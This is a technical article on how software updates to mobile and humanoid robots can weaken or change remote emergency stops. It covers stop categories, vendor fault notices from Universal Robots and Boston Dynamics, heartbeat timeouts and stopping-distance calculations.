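# Keeping deployed robots controllable across software updates

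## How a remote stop works and what a software update can change

A mobile robot moves itself around a workplace, a street or a home on wheels or legs. A humanoid robot is a mobile robot with a roughly human shape. Warehouses and factories have begun to use both. Unlike older industrial machines, these robots keep changing after they are sold. Their makers release new firmware (the low-level code stored in a device's chips) and new learned models, and either can change how the robot walks, turns or reaches.

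The person who has to stop such a robot, here called the supervisor, may be across the hall or in another building. When the supervisor presses the stop button on a hand-held device or a screen, a signal travels by radio to software on the robot and then to the motors. The supervisor sees only the part of this process that happens on the device or screen.

This equipment is recent for humanoids. Tech Briefs (2025) reported a talk in which Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained that the industry lacked even the "easy big red button". By October 2026, Agility had teamed up with the safety company FORT Robotics on a pendant that lets a manager stop Agility's next robot, Digit 5 (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). Agility designed Digit 5 to work without a safety cage and plans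 to ship it in 2027.

### Emergency stops, protective stops and overrides

A person starts an emergency stop by hand to end or limit a dangerous situation, while the robot's own safety system starts a protective stop, for example when someone comes too close. Digit 5 watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (Agility, quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Stopping and sitting down are protective stops in this sense, but walking around the person is ordinary avoidance.

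Engineers treat the emergency stop as a backup to other protection. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, reminds customers in its *Product Notice* (2025) that the emergency stop does not safeguard personnel and only gives them a manual way to lessen injury or damage. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, working in a small conveyor cell at Siemens. A light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it) guarded the open side. The curtain and the cell's layout provided most of the protection, and the emergency button supplemented them. A supervisor's remote stop is likewise a backup for cases that automatic protection misses.

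An override is a broader term for any remote command that replaces what the robot was doing, whether the command is to halt, retreat or let the supervisor steer. Overrides often travel over the same connection as everyday driving commands. According to LimX Dynamics' *Oli EDU SDK Development Guide*, the humanoid Oli receives commands to stand, sit or walk from the user's terminal over an ordinary network connection. Such an override needs much more of the robot's software to be working than a simple power cut does.

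Stops also differ in what happens to motor power. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts them into three categories on this basis.

- **Stop category 0** cuts power at once. Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has a stop level of this kind named CUT, which Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* defines as an immediate cut of actuator power. The robot then drops where it stands.
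- **Stop category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and cuts power afterwards. Agility added such a stop to Digit, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports. Spot's gentler level, SETTLE_THEN_CUT, follows the same order: the robot tries to halt, sits down and only then loses power.
- **Stop category 2** is a controlled stop with power left on. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, the company's arms do this when a light curtain or scanner trips: the arm holds its position and the safety system checks that it stays there.

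The stop category affects the arm's motion as well as its power. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop makes each joint brake as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas a category 1 stop keeps the arm on that path until it stands still.

Real robots do not always fit these categories. The G1 in the Siemens cell stops on its feet with its motors still working to keep it balanced, which seems to match category 2. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but leave the question open until someone verifies whether and when the robot removes power. Two stop buttons for the same robot can also work differently, so practising with one does not show a supervisor what the other does. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the push button on the body of the four-legged RBQ makes all the joints stiff and slow to move,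 so the robot may sink to the floor, while the emergency button in the app cuts power to every motor.

### The layers of software

The motor-drive firmware is the software closest to the hardware. It runs in the joints and turns a requested position or force into electric current. Rainbow Robotics' *Bootloader* lists separate firmware files for the joints of a robot's head and arms. For example, the first joint of the left arm has its own file, and the next two joints share one.

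Some robots have a safety controller beside the main computer, with its own hardware and software, that handles only safety functions such as the stop. Digit carries a dedicated industrial computer that can step in when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. A wheeled robot from Husarion has a simpler version, an emergency unit that stops the motor drivers as soon as the signal from the main computer breaks off, according to the company's *EMU Configuration*. The G1 that Ding and colleagues used has no safety-rated computer on board, so the stop command goes to the robot's ordinary walking software.

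The balance and motion control layer keeps the robot upright and converts "walk over there" into joint movements. Programmers used to write it by hand. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the American company Figure reports that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ with a single learned controller, System 0, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation. A model release from Figure can therefore replace the layer that keeps the robot upright.

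The task policy sits above this layer and decides how the robot moves while it does its job. Traditional humanoids used fairly separate controllers for walking and grasping. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes how Helix 02 makes decisions for the whole body in one learned system. Task control is therefore getting harder to separate from balance, and retraining for a new chore may change both.

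The top layer is the cloud service and the operator's app. This layer gives robots their assignments and, on some models such as the RBQ, also has a stop button.

The upper layers (the app, the cloud service, the task policy and the main motion software) are the easiest for makers to change over a network, and probably change most often. There seems to be no public survey of this, only individual cases. In *D1 modules OTA*, a set of update instructions for a legged robot that can also run on wheels, the user installs the main software from the network with one command, then stops that software and loads the controller and motor firmware with a separate tool. Firmware 1.4.5 for the Unitree G1 let owners record new motions and replay them through an app, according to *Unitree G1 Firmware Update Adds Training Mode*, a post by the reseller RoboStore. Safety software changes too. Universal Robots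 plans to offer new safety functions to owners of existing arms as a free software upgrade.

### Three conditions for remote control

A remote stop works only if a person notices the danger in time, the command reaches the robot, and the robot can obey without causing new harm, for instance by falling on someone when its motors lose power. A software update can undo any of these conditions even if it doesn't change the stop button.

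A software update can make it harder for a supervisor to notice that a robot needs to be stopped. Version 4.1.0 of Spot's software introduced an experimental route planner that lets the robot walk around large obstacles. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, Spot may stray up to 6 m from its recorded path with this planner on, compared with 1.5 m under the default planner and 0.25 m under strict path following. The company advises caution because the robot may walk into a hazardous area. The update changes nothing unless someone chooses this planner. If someone does, a supervisor whose camera covers the old corridor, or who relies on knowing where the robot usually goes, could lose sight of it when a stop is needed.

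An update can also change how a stop command reaches the robot. Up to version 3.2, Spot's motors would not power up until at least one outside device had registered with the emergency-stop service and kept confirming its connection at short intervals. From version 3.3, an operator can run the robot without that service. This is a documented option, and there are other ways to halt a Spot. But if a site uses the option and keeps an old stop program on a laptop, the program has no registered endpoint from which to send CUT. A later release also let operators choose what the robot does when it loses contact, so two robots of the same model can respond differently to a dropped connection.

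The third condition, and the least visible, is that the robot must be in a state from which it can stop safely. A humanoid stops when a fallback controller takes over and brings it to a safe state, such as standing still with both feet on the ground. This works from some states and fails from others. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe-stoppable set as all the states from which the fallback controller has at least a chosen probability of reaching its end pose without a fall or a forbidden collision. The fallback controller determines the boundary of this set, while the task policy determines which states the robot visits. If the maker ships a new task policy that leans further or steps faster but leaves the fallback controller unchanged, the robot may sometimes be outside the set, where pressing the stop button can end in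 a fall. This follows from the definitions and is not a recorded accident, but it means that testing the stop under the old policy does not show whether it will work under the new one.

### How far the robot travels before it stands still

Whether a stop comes in time is partly a matter of distance. For a machine that brakes evenly,

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where d is the distance the robot covers between the first sign of danger and standstill, v is its speed, t is the total delay before it begins to brake, and a is its braking deceleration. The first term is the ground it covers at full speed while nothing has happened yet: the supervisor is noticing and pressing, the radio is transmitting, the robot's software is processing the command. The second term is the braking distance. Slowing from v to zero takes v/a seconds, and the average speed during that time is v/2, which multiplies out to v²/(2a).

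Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, the supervisor takes one second to react, the link and software add 0.3 seconds, and the robot brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 1.3 m before braking and 0.25 m while braking, a total of about 1.55 m. If an update doubles its speed, the total more than doubles, to 3.6 m, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the new gait also brakes half as hard, the total is 4.6 m.

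Ding and colleagues broke the delay down for their G1 cell, with the light curtain in place of a human:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the intrusion | 11 ms |
| Input module of the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller's program cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio transmission | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

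The robot's own reaction takes far longer than everything before it. The paper gives a worst-case delay of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum of the largest values only if the radio performs normally. If the radio takes the full 192 ms that the system allows before treating the link as lost, the sum is nearer 1.3 seconds. However, the paper's formula counts braking time in the delay and then adds a braking distance, so it tends to overestimate the stopping distance.

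People may also be moving while the robot stops. ISO 13855, the standard for placing light curtains, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, at which a person covers almost 1.8 m in 1.1 seconds. Rainbow Robotics tells RBQ users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground and more on slopes, where the robot can keep sliding or rolling after the power is off. The formula also simplifies how legged robots stop, since a walking robot may have to finish its step before it can brake.

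### How engineers rate a stop

Safety engineers rate a safety function by how often it is likely to fail dangerously. For a stop, a dangerous failure means not working when someone needs it. The standard ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels from a to e, with e the most reliable, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), of which 3 is the highest. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop that cuts power through two heavy-duty switches. The design has a rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours and reaches level e.

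Universal Robots' arms are certified to level d, roughly equivalent to SIL 2, and Digit's safety controller also meets level d. The G1's part of the stopping chain has no rating because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails.

The hourly rates come largely from data about components, such as how many times a switch can operate before it wears out and what share of faults the diagnostics catch. A programming error, however, is present in every robot as soon as the faulty version is installed, and a good hardware rating does little to reveal it. In October 2025, after its arms had been certified, Universal Robots warned customers that with some software versions, pressing the emergency button might stop an arm without cutting its drive power.

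## Documented cases in which robot software weakened or changed a stop

The October 2025 warning concerned PolyScope, the software that runs Universal Robots' arms. One version of it broke an emergency stop. Other cases are less direct. Sometimes the stop worked, but the robot accepted commands it should have refused or gave its operator false information about what it was doing. Sometimes a maker made an always-on protection optional, or gave the robot new ways to move without changing the stop. Most of the cases below come from Universal Robots and Boston Dynamics, which publish their notices and release notes.

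### Errors in the stop itself

In the October 2025 fault, an arm stops but may keep its drive power. The fault affects all UR Series arms and some e-Series arms that run PolyScope 5.22 or 5.23, or version 10.9 or 10.10 of PolyScope X, a parallel product.

Universal Robots has some reason to play down the danger. Its testers found the error under unusual circumstances and had great difficulty reproducing it, and the company knew of no case in the field. The safety system also monitors the stopped arm and cuts power immediately if it moves. The company therefore sees no risk of injury, though it concedes that the stop no longer meets the requirements of stop category 1. Still, monitoring a powered arm is a weaker safeguard than removing its power, because the arm has to start moving before the safety system can respond.

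Version 5.22.0 came out on 23 May 2025, almost five months before the warning. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.22.x.x* (2025) describes two other changes to stopping. The stop monitoring became more tolerant of small movements in joints already near standstill, because pressing the emergency button had sometimes triggered a safety violation. Users could also now limit how sharply the arm accelerates its load, so that suction grippers don't drop things. That limit is off by default, but when turned on, it also applies to emergency stops and can lengthen the braking distance. Universal Robots draws no link between these changes and the October fault.

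A stop can also be too harsh. Universal Robots' *SAFETY NOTICE* (2025), dated 6 March, concerns UR20 and UR30 arms running software versions 5.15.0 to 5.21.0. Under extreme conditions, when the safety system inferred an internal fault, it stopped the arm so hard that damage built up in the joint. The joint could eventually fail and seriously injure or kill someone within reach, although the company had no reports of this. Pressing the stop button once and watching the arm halt would probably not have revealed the problem, because each stop worked and the damage accumulated over time.

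Other errors affected ordinary commands, which a supervisor is likely to use more often than the emergency button. Universal Robots' software version 5.26.0, from July 2026, fixed a race condition, an error in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. According to the company's *Release note Software version 5.26.x* (2026), the error could make the controller ignore start, stop, pause and resume commands "in extremely rare circumstances". Before release 4.0.1 of the software for Boston Dynamics' Spot robot, two programming commands for shutting the robot down might leave it energized, according to the company. The gentler of the two still switched off the motors but not the rest of the robot.

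Some changes to a stop are improvements. In Spot's first release, the robot cut power to its motors as soon as it lost contact with a registered stop device. From release 1.1, Boston Dynamics let operators have the robot try to sit before cutting power. This is gentler on the robot and safer for anyone beside it, but the motors stay on longer, and a supervisor who learned the old behaviour could mistake the delay for a failed stop.

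### Remote commands that got through, and false displays

When someone works beside an arm with a teach pendant (a hand-held control panel), the arm should refuse commands from anywhere else. Otherwise a person in another room could set it moving without knowing that anyone is there. Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026), dated 24 March, describes a failure of this lockout in versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0. The company lists five conditions that must all hold before the fault becomes dangerous:

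- A user has opened network ports that are closed when the arm ships.
- The services behind those ports are running, although the settings screen shows them as disabled.
- These services fail to refuse remote commands.
- An operator within reach of the arm is moving it with the pendant in manual mode.
- An outside party connects to a running service and makes the arm move.

Universal Robots rates the probability of this hazard as low and had received no reports of it, but warns that it could cause serious injury or death. The second and third conditions are the software faults, so an affected arm already meets them and only the other three remain. A site that supervises its robots remotely may have opened the ports deliberately and may receive outside connections every day. At such a site, the danger may depend mostly on whether someone is standing next to the arm.

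Universal Robots' *Unexpected Motion* (2021) covers a fault in software versions 5.9.3 and 5.9.4 on arms with an external switch for choosing between automatic and manual mode. If that switch was set to automatic and the operator selected manual on the pendant, the pendant could show the wrong mode. In manual mode, the arm moves only while the operator holds the pendant's enabling switch halfway. In automatic mode the enabling switch is inactive, so releasing it would not have stopped the arm. The company stressed that all safety functions were working properly. That was true, but an operator who thought the arm was in manual mode could have relied on the enabling switch to stop it.

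Universal Robots' *Product Alert* (2024) describes a similar confusion in software versions 5.13 to 5.18. On arms that combined an enabling switch with PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety signals over an industrial network, an operator could believe that no program was running while one was controlling the arm.

Other machines can also misread an arm. An arm on PROFIsafe reports its state to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the computer that coordinates the equipment around it. In version 5.25.0, from December 2025, Universal Robots reversed the meaning of most of these reports to comply with the PROFIsafe standard. A 1 used to mean that the arm was moving. According to Universal Robots' *Changes to PROFIsafe 5.25*, a 0 now means that the arm is moving, and a 0 also means that someone has pressed the robot's emergency button. The new convention is probably safer, because a lost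 signal normally reads as 0, so the PLC then treats the arm as moving.

A PLC that still runs its old program, however, would treat a moving arm as stationary. If it unlocks a gate whenever the arm stands still, it could let someone in while the arm is moving. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.25.x* (2026) calls the reversal "a breaking change to all existing field installations of PROFIsafe". The company's upgrade guide requires a certified safety officer to authorize the change with a password. The stop button works as before.

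### Fixes that carried another fault

Anyone who followed the company's advice to update could install a version with a different fault. The table lists the five notices by PolyScope 5 version number.

| Date of notice | Affected versions | Fault | Fixed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 5.9.3–5.9.4 | Pendant shows the wrong mode | 5.10.0 |
| October 2024 | 5.13–5.18 | Operator may think no program is running | 5.18.1 |
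| March 2025 | 5.15.0–5.21.0 (UR20 and UR30 only) | Harsh stops damage joints | 5.21.2 |
| October 2025 | 5.22–5.23 | Drive power may stay on after an emergency stop | 5.24 |
| March 2026 | 5.17.0–5.25.0 | Arm accepts remote commands it should refuse | 5.25.1 |

Version 5.24 fixed the drive-power fault but had the lockout fault, as did 5.18.1 and 5.21.2, which fixed the two earlier faults. The March 2025 notice recommended version 5.21.2 "or higher", and an owner who followed that advice in the summer of 2025 by installing 5.22 got the drive-power fault. Versions 5.22 and 5.23 already had the lockout fault, so moving from them to 5.24 removed the drive-power fault without adding the other. These problems therefore do not mean that customers should have refused the updates.

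A fix can also bring changes that the customer did not ask for. Version 5.25.1 fixed the lockout fault, but customers who updated from 5.24 also got the reversed PROFIsafe signals. The release notes for 5.25.1 came out five days before the safety notice and do not describe the lockout fault. The closest entry is "Security fixes", so a customer who read only the release notes would have had little reason to update quickly.

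Version 5.12, which Universal Robots kept under long-term support, is outside the affected range in all four notices since 2024. Staying on an old version can therefore avoid new errors, but not undiscovered ones already in that version.

These robots are arms on fixed bases, and not everything about them applies to a robot that walks. Leaving the power on after a stop was a fault on the arm, but the G1 in the Siemens cell needs power after a stop to keep its balance. The lockout fault applies more directly, because it depends on network services and a settings screen and has little to do with the machine's shape. A humanoid that accepts a remote command to walk while a technician is working on it would be at least as dangerous as an arm that accepts a remote command to move.

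### Protections that became optional

Before release 3.3, Spot's motors would not power up until an outside device, called a stop endpoint, had registered. Release 3.3 made the endpoint optional. *What's New in Spot Release 3.3* (Motion and Mechatronics, 2023) dates the release to June 2023. The release notes give no reason for the change. The most closely related entry for 3.3.0 describes a change to the error code returned when someone tries to power on Spot after it has lost contact with a stop endpoint. The code now refers to a "keepalive" instead of the emergency stop.

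Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a service that brings together the robot's responses to a lost connection and lets an operator choose among them, such as having the robot return along its route before its motors switch off. It also states that an emergency-stop configuration is no longer required, and that the robot can operate without a keepalive policy. The new service left beta only with release 4.1.0, so the emergency-stop configuration seems to have become optional before its replacement was finished.

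Boston Dynamics may have judged that Spot had enough other ways to stop. When it announced the features of release 3.3, the company also introduced a physical emergency button on the robot's back, alongside the quick-stop controls on the tablet and in Orbit, its fleet software. But a software update cannot add the button to an older Spot, and a supervisor in another building cannot press it.

The old rule allowed a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, according to Boston Dynamics, so an operator could satisfy it with a device that checked in only once every 18 hours. It did guarantee that somebody had set up a remote stop before the robot first moved. Since version 3.3, each site has had to make sure of that itself. Boston Dynamics has not fully updated its documentation to reflect the change. *Robot Services* still tells developers that a program in control of the robot "will need to maintain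 the software stop".

Later Spot releases and other makers' updates have loosened protections in smaller ways. PolyScope 5.25.1, which fixed the lockout fault, also let users switch off a limit on wrist torque that prevents the arm from clamping something between its wrist and its lower arm. According to Universal Robots, this safety function had previously been active on every robot. It stays on by default, and the company asks anyone who disables it to guard against clamping by other means. Spot release 4.0.0 added one setting that removes the protection against unexpectedly fast arm movements and another that stops the robot from cancelling an unsafe arm motion. Boston Dynamics urges "extreme caution" with both.

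In these examples nothing changes until someone picks the new setting, but a changed default affects every robot that takes the update. For example, version 5.1.0 of the AIRBOT robot arm's software, from April 2025, introduced collision protection, and a later version switched it off by default. The changelog lists the new default among the bug fixes, where a site that relied on the protection could easily overlook it.

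### New movements, same stop

The optional long-range planner in Spot 4.1.0 lets the robot move up to 6 m to either side of its recorded path, so a supervisor has to watch a band 12 m wide, compared with 3 m under the default planner. Boston Dynamics intends it for large obstacles that were not there when the operator recorded the route. The same release lets operators forbid stairs and make the robot keep clear of hazards it detects, so a site that needs the longer detours can still restrict some of the robot's movement.

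Software updates can also change whether a closed door stops a robot. The announcement that introduced the emergency button also introduced a beta feature that let Spot's arm open doors during autonomous missions. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* (2026) reported release 5.1 in January, and according to The Robot Report, that release lets Spot open doors without an arm. A site that had relied on closed doors to keep the robot in its area would need to reconsider that boundary before using the new feature.

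Release 5.1 also gave every customer seven built-in dances that need no extra licence. Boston Dynamics calls them safe and reliable, and tells operators to keep people at a distance while the robot performs them. A dance probably puts the legs into positions that walking does not, so a stop that works well during a walk may end differently during a dance. The same question applies to the firmware for the Unitree G1, a humanoid, that let owners record and replay their own motions, except that Unitree cannot know those motions in advance.

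An update can also change a robot's movement unintentionally. For version 5.26.0, Universal Robots rebuilt its control software for 64-bit processing, which can very slightly change the sines and cosines it calculates. Near a singularity, a pose in which the arm loses a direction of movement, that difference can make the software choose different joint angles for the same hand position. Universal Robots expects this only in "rare corner cases". An old program could then move the elbow through space that used to stay empty, and a supervisor would have no obvious reason to expect it.

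### What goes unreported

These cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because Universal Robots and Boston Dynamics do not state in these documents how many robots ran each version or how often people pressed stop. A company that publishes its errors will also look worse than one that keeps them private. None of the faults occurred in a humanoid, so they are poor evidence of how often updates weaken a humanoid's stop.

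These cases are better evidence about testing. Universal Robots says in each of its three most recent notices that internal testing found the fault, which reflects well on its engineers. But the lockout fault had by then persisted through nine release series, from version 5.17 into 5.25.

The lack of customer complaints is reassuring only for faults that a customer could see, such as a broken joint. When drive power stays on after an emergency stop, the arm stands still as it would after a proper stop, so an operator would have to check the power to notice the fault.

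## How the stop command reaches the robot, and what happens when the link fails

Universal Robots' lockout fault let an arm accept remote commands that it should have rejected. A robot can also fail to receive a stop command sent by radio. It may have walked behind a steel rack, the battery in the supervisor's remote may have died, or another transmitter may be interfering with the signal. In each case the robot receives no stop signal, just as when nobody has pressed the button, so it keeps walking.

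If the robot has to send a receipt for each stop command, the supervisor can tell from a missing receipt that the stop failed, but the robot is still moving. The failure may also come just when a stop is needed, because a robot that has strayed from its route is more likely both to need stopping and to be out of range.

Engineers therefore have the supervisor's device send a heartbeat, a short message that it repeats until someone presses stop. The robot may move only while heartbeats keep arriving, and it stops if none arrives within a set timeout. It now also stops when the steel rack, the dead battery or the interfering transmitter cuts off the heartbeats.

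IEC 62745, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for wireless machine controls (IEC, 2017), provides for two kinds of stop. An active stop happens when the remote sends a stop signal, and a passive stop happens when the machine receives no valid signal. The standard also requires a quick way to stop the remote from transmitting, such as a battery that comes out without a tool. If the stop button jams, a supervisor can then still stop the machine by removing the battery.

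*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a wireless stop system for a tracked rescue robot, with about €83 of parts. The hand-held sender transmits 20 times a second over two short-range radio links and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower long-range radio. If the robot receives nothing on any of the three links for 300 ms, it cuts power to its motors.

The team switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings. The signal took 8 ms on average with a clear line of sight at 12 m, and 33 ms through a building wall, with a worst case of 128 ms. Over LoRa alone it took 249 ms. A constant delay of that length does not trigger the 300 ms timeout, because the timer counts from the last message received and every message is late by the same amount. If the LoRa link failed, the robot would wait 300 ms after receiving the last message, which would have been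 sent about 250 ms before it arrived.

### Spot's check-in, step by step

Boston Dynamics documents Spot's heartbeat in unusual detail. Operators who use this optional heartbeat go through these steps:

1. Configuration: a program on a tablet or laptop sends the robot a list of the stop endpoints it should expect, with a timeout for each. One endpoint has a special role, and the robot's firmware checks its messages.
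2. Registration: each endpoint on the list signs up with the robot.
3. Check-in: each endpoint repeatedly sends a message that contains a stop level and the answer to the robot's latest challenge.
4. Timeout: the robot restarts an endpoint's timer after every correct check-in, and begins to stop if the timer runs out.

The challenge is a 64-bit number, and the correct answer is the same number with every bit flipped. With four bits, the answer to 1011 would be 0100. The robot's reply to each check-in contains a new challenge. A wrong answer does not restart the timer, so a program that keeps repeating an old message cannot keep the robot running. The scheme also detects the constant delay that a simpler timer misses. An endpoint cannot send its next correct answer until it receives the new challenge, so the robot stops if the round trip takes longer than the timeout.

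The stop level in each check-in is CUT, the gentler SETTLE_THEN_CUT, or NONE, which permits motor power but does not switch it on. The motors can have power only if every endpoint on the list has registered, has checked in with NONE and is within its timeout. If the endpoints disagree, the strictest level applies.

A stop command is an ordinary heartbeat with a different level in it. In the client library that Boston Dynamics (2023) supplies to developers, pressing stop sends CUT immediately. If that message is lost, the regular heartbeats that follow also carry CUT, and if those fail too, the timer runs out.

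According to an interface file from Boston Dynamics (2022), an expired timer has the same effect as SETTLE_THEN_CUT, and a second timer cuts the power regardless of what the robot is doing, typically three or four seconds later. A supervisor who presses CUT during a radio failure therefore gets a delayed SETTLE_THEN_CUT, which is gentler than the stop they asked for.

Heartbeats show that a program is running and that the link works, but not that anyone is watching. In the 2023 library, a background process sends the heartbeats, so they may continue after the window with the stop button has frozen. Developers can add a test that must succeed before each heartbeat is sent, but the default test always succeeds.

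The length of the timeout matters as much as the mechanism. The library checks in three times per timeout by default, so at Spot's 18-hour maximum it would send a heartbeat about every six hours. Even with every part of the scheme working correctly, the robot could walk for most of a day after losing contact.

### Keepalive policies

Spot's newer Keepalive service lets a program attach several actions to one timer. Boston Dynamics gives this example of a policy:

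| Time without a check-in | Action |
|---|---|
| 10 s | Record an event |
| 15 s | Begin AutoReturn, which walks the robot back along its route |
| 25 s | Shut off motor power |
| 60 s | Turn off the robot |

Each check-in resets the timer to zero. A robot that has walked out of radio range may therefore regain contact on its way back and carry on. Otherwise, it can walk for ten seconds before its motors switch off, so it may end up sitting in a corridor far from its starting point.

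This sequence suits an inspection robot on an empty site better than a robot among people. For the first 15 seconds, the policy does not change the robot's movement, and then it starts a new movement. A supervisor who lost the link while trying to stop the robot would see it turn round and walk. The service can instead be configured to bring the robot to a controlled stop as its first action.

Spot can also delete a policy when a new program takes control. Programs take control through a lease, a numbered permission to command the robot. If a policy is tied to lease 6, Spot deletes the policy when it issues lease 7. That makes sense if the old program has finished its work, but the new program then has to set its own policy. Registering a stop endpoint automatically creates a matching policy, which Boston Dynamics tells developers they can safely remove.

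### How far the robot travels after the link fails

The stopping-distance formula d = v·t + v²/(2a) also applies when the link fails, if t is the timeout plus the robot's reaction time. The supervisor's reaction time isn't included because the robot stops whether or not anyone has noticed the failure.

Suppose heartbeats arrive every 50 ms, the timeout is 200 ms, and the robot takes 50 ms to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². In the worst case, the link fails just after a heartbeat, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.375 m before braking and 0.5625 m while braking, or 0.94 m in total. If the link fails just before the next heartbeat is due, 50 ms of the timeout has already passed, so the robot travels about 8 cm less after the failure.

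If an update then raises the speed to 2.0 m/s, the robot travels 1.5 m before stopping. Shortening the timeout cannot restore the old distance, because braking alone takes 1.0 m at the new speed. The site has to limit the speed, have the robot brake harder or keep people farther away.

Ding and colleagues tested a lost link on the G1 in their Siemens cell, where the timeout was at most 192 ms. They broke the connection three times in each of four ways: switching off the access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and halting the safety controller that sends the messages. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, which is roughly the timeout plus the time the robot takes to stop walking.

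The trials are good evidence that the mechanism works when the link fails completely. They are weaker evidence that it works when the link drops in and out, and the team left tests of packet loss for later. The robot also stayed within range of one access point. A robot that crosses a warehouse has to switch between access points, which can add delay.

### Why a shorter timeout causes false stops

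A short timeout reduces the distance but makes the robot stop for harmless gaps in the radio signal. With a heartbeat every 50 ms, the device sends 72,000 an hour. If each has the same probability p of getting lost, independently of the others, the expected number of runs of at least n losses per hour is

72,000 × (1 − p) × pⁿ

The factor (1 − p) is there because each run of missed heartbeats begins after one that arrived. The table's figures hold if a 200 ms timeout expires after four missed heartbeats.

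| Timeout | Missed heartbeats | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Distance at 2.0 m/s | False stops with 1% loss | False stops with 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 2 | 0.79 m | 1.30 m | 7 an hour | about 650 an hour |
| 200 ms | 4 | 0.94 m | 1.50 m | 1 in 1,400 hours | 6 or 7 an hour |
| 300 ms | 6 | 1.09 m | 1.70 m | 1 in 14 million hours | 1 in 15 hours |

On these figures, raising the timeout from 200 to 300 ms looks worthwhile. The robot travels 15 cm farther at the lower speed, but false stops at 1% loss are nearly eliminated. False stops affect safety as well as productivity, because operators who see several an hour will be tempted to set a very long timeout or switch the heartbeat off.

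The result in the 200 ms row depends on exact timing, though. The fourth heartbeat is due at exactly 200 ms, so if it arrives a millisecond late, three losses are enough to stop the robot. At 1% loss, the robot would then stop falsely about every 14 hours instead of every 1,400 hours. A careful designer would set the timeout slightly above a multiple of the heartbeat interval.

A larger problem is that radio losses are rarely independent. A robot behind a rack loses every message until it comes out. Suppose the link fails for 300 ms once every 30 seconds and loses nothing otherwise. The average loss is still 1%, but the robot misses about six heartbeats in a row during each gap, so it stops 120 times an hour. If the same 1% came as a 100 ms gap every ten seconds, the gaps would never trigger a stop.

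The average loss rate is therefore a poor guide to choosing a timeout. Engineers need to measure how long the gaps last on the actual site. *On the Suitability of Wi-Fi for Interconnecting Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments* (Chiavassa, Scanzio and Cena, 2025) describes the need for bounded delay on most packets in real-time control, but for a heartbeat, the rare long gaps matter most.

### Messages that arrive late, twice or damaged

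Radio equipment can also deliver a heartbeat that the robot should not accept. For example, a network queue might delay an "all clear" message until after the supervisor has pressed stop.

Safety engineers handle this with the black-channel principle. They assume that everything between the two ends of the link, including radios, access points and network drivers, may do anything to a message. Safety software at the two ends runs all the checks, so the Wi-Fi equipment doesn't need to be certified. PROFIsafe, the protocol in the Siemens cell, works this way, although the G1 had no safety-rated computer to run the checks at its end.

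IEC 61784-3, the general standard for such protocols from the IEC (2021), distinguishes eight kinds of communication error. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes a safety protocol of its own, matches each of them to the measures that detect it:

| Error | Measures that detect it |
|---|---|
| Damaged message | Checksum |
| Repeated message | Running number, timeout |
| Wrong order | Running number |
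| Lost message | Running number, timeout |
| Late message | Timeout |
| Inserted message | Running number |
| Message posing as a genuine one | Running number, sender's ID, checksum |
| Message from or for the wrong device | Sender's ID |

The checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the contents of the message and the receiver recalculates. In the OPC Foundation's protocol, the receiver discards every faulty message. If errors become too frequent, the receiver stops passing on real values and substitutes safe ones, which for a stop signal would mean "stop". The OPC Foundation designed the protocol to become practically unusable if the channel produces more than one error per 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on the safety level. A bad radio link should therefore make the robot stop repeatedly.

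No checksum catches every error, so IEC 62745 limits how many may slip through. It assumes that the radio flips one bit in 1,000, and designers can then meet the basic requirement by keeping the probability of accepting a damaged message below 1 in 100 million. For a stop, there is a stricter rule:

Λ = R × ν × b

where Λ is the expected number of undetected errors per hour, R is the probability of an undetected error per message, ν is the number of safety messages per hour and b is the number of receivers. Λ must stay below 1% of the rate of dangerous failures that the designer has specified for the stop.

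If a stop may fail dangerously once in a million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, Λ must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. With 72,000 heartbeats an hour and one receiver, R must be below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, which is 72,000 times stricter than the basic requirement. Doubling the heartbeat rate would halve the permitted R, so an update that sends heartbeats more often to prevent false stops also requires rechecking the checksum.

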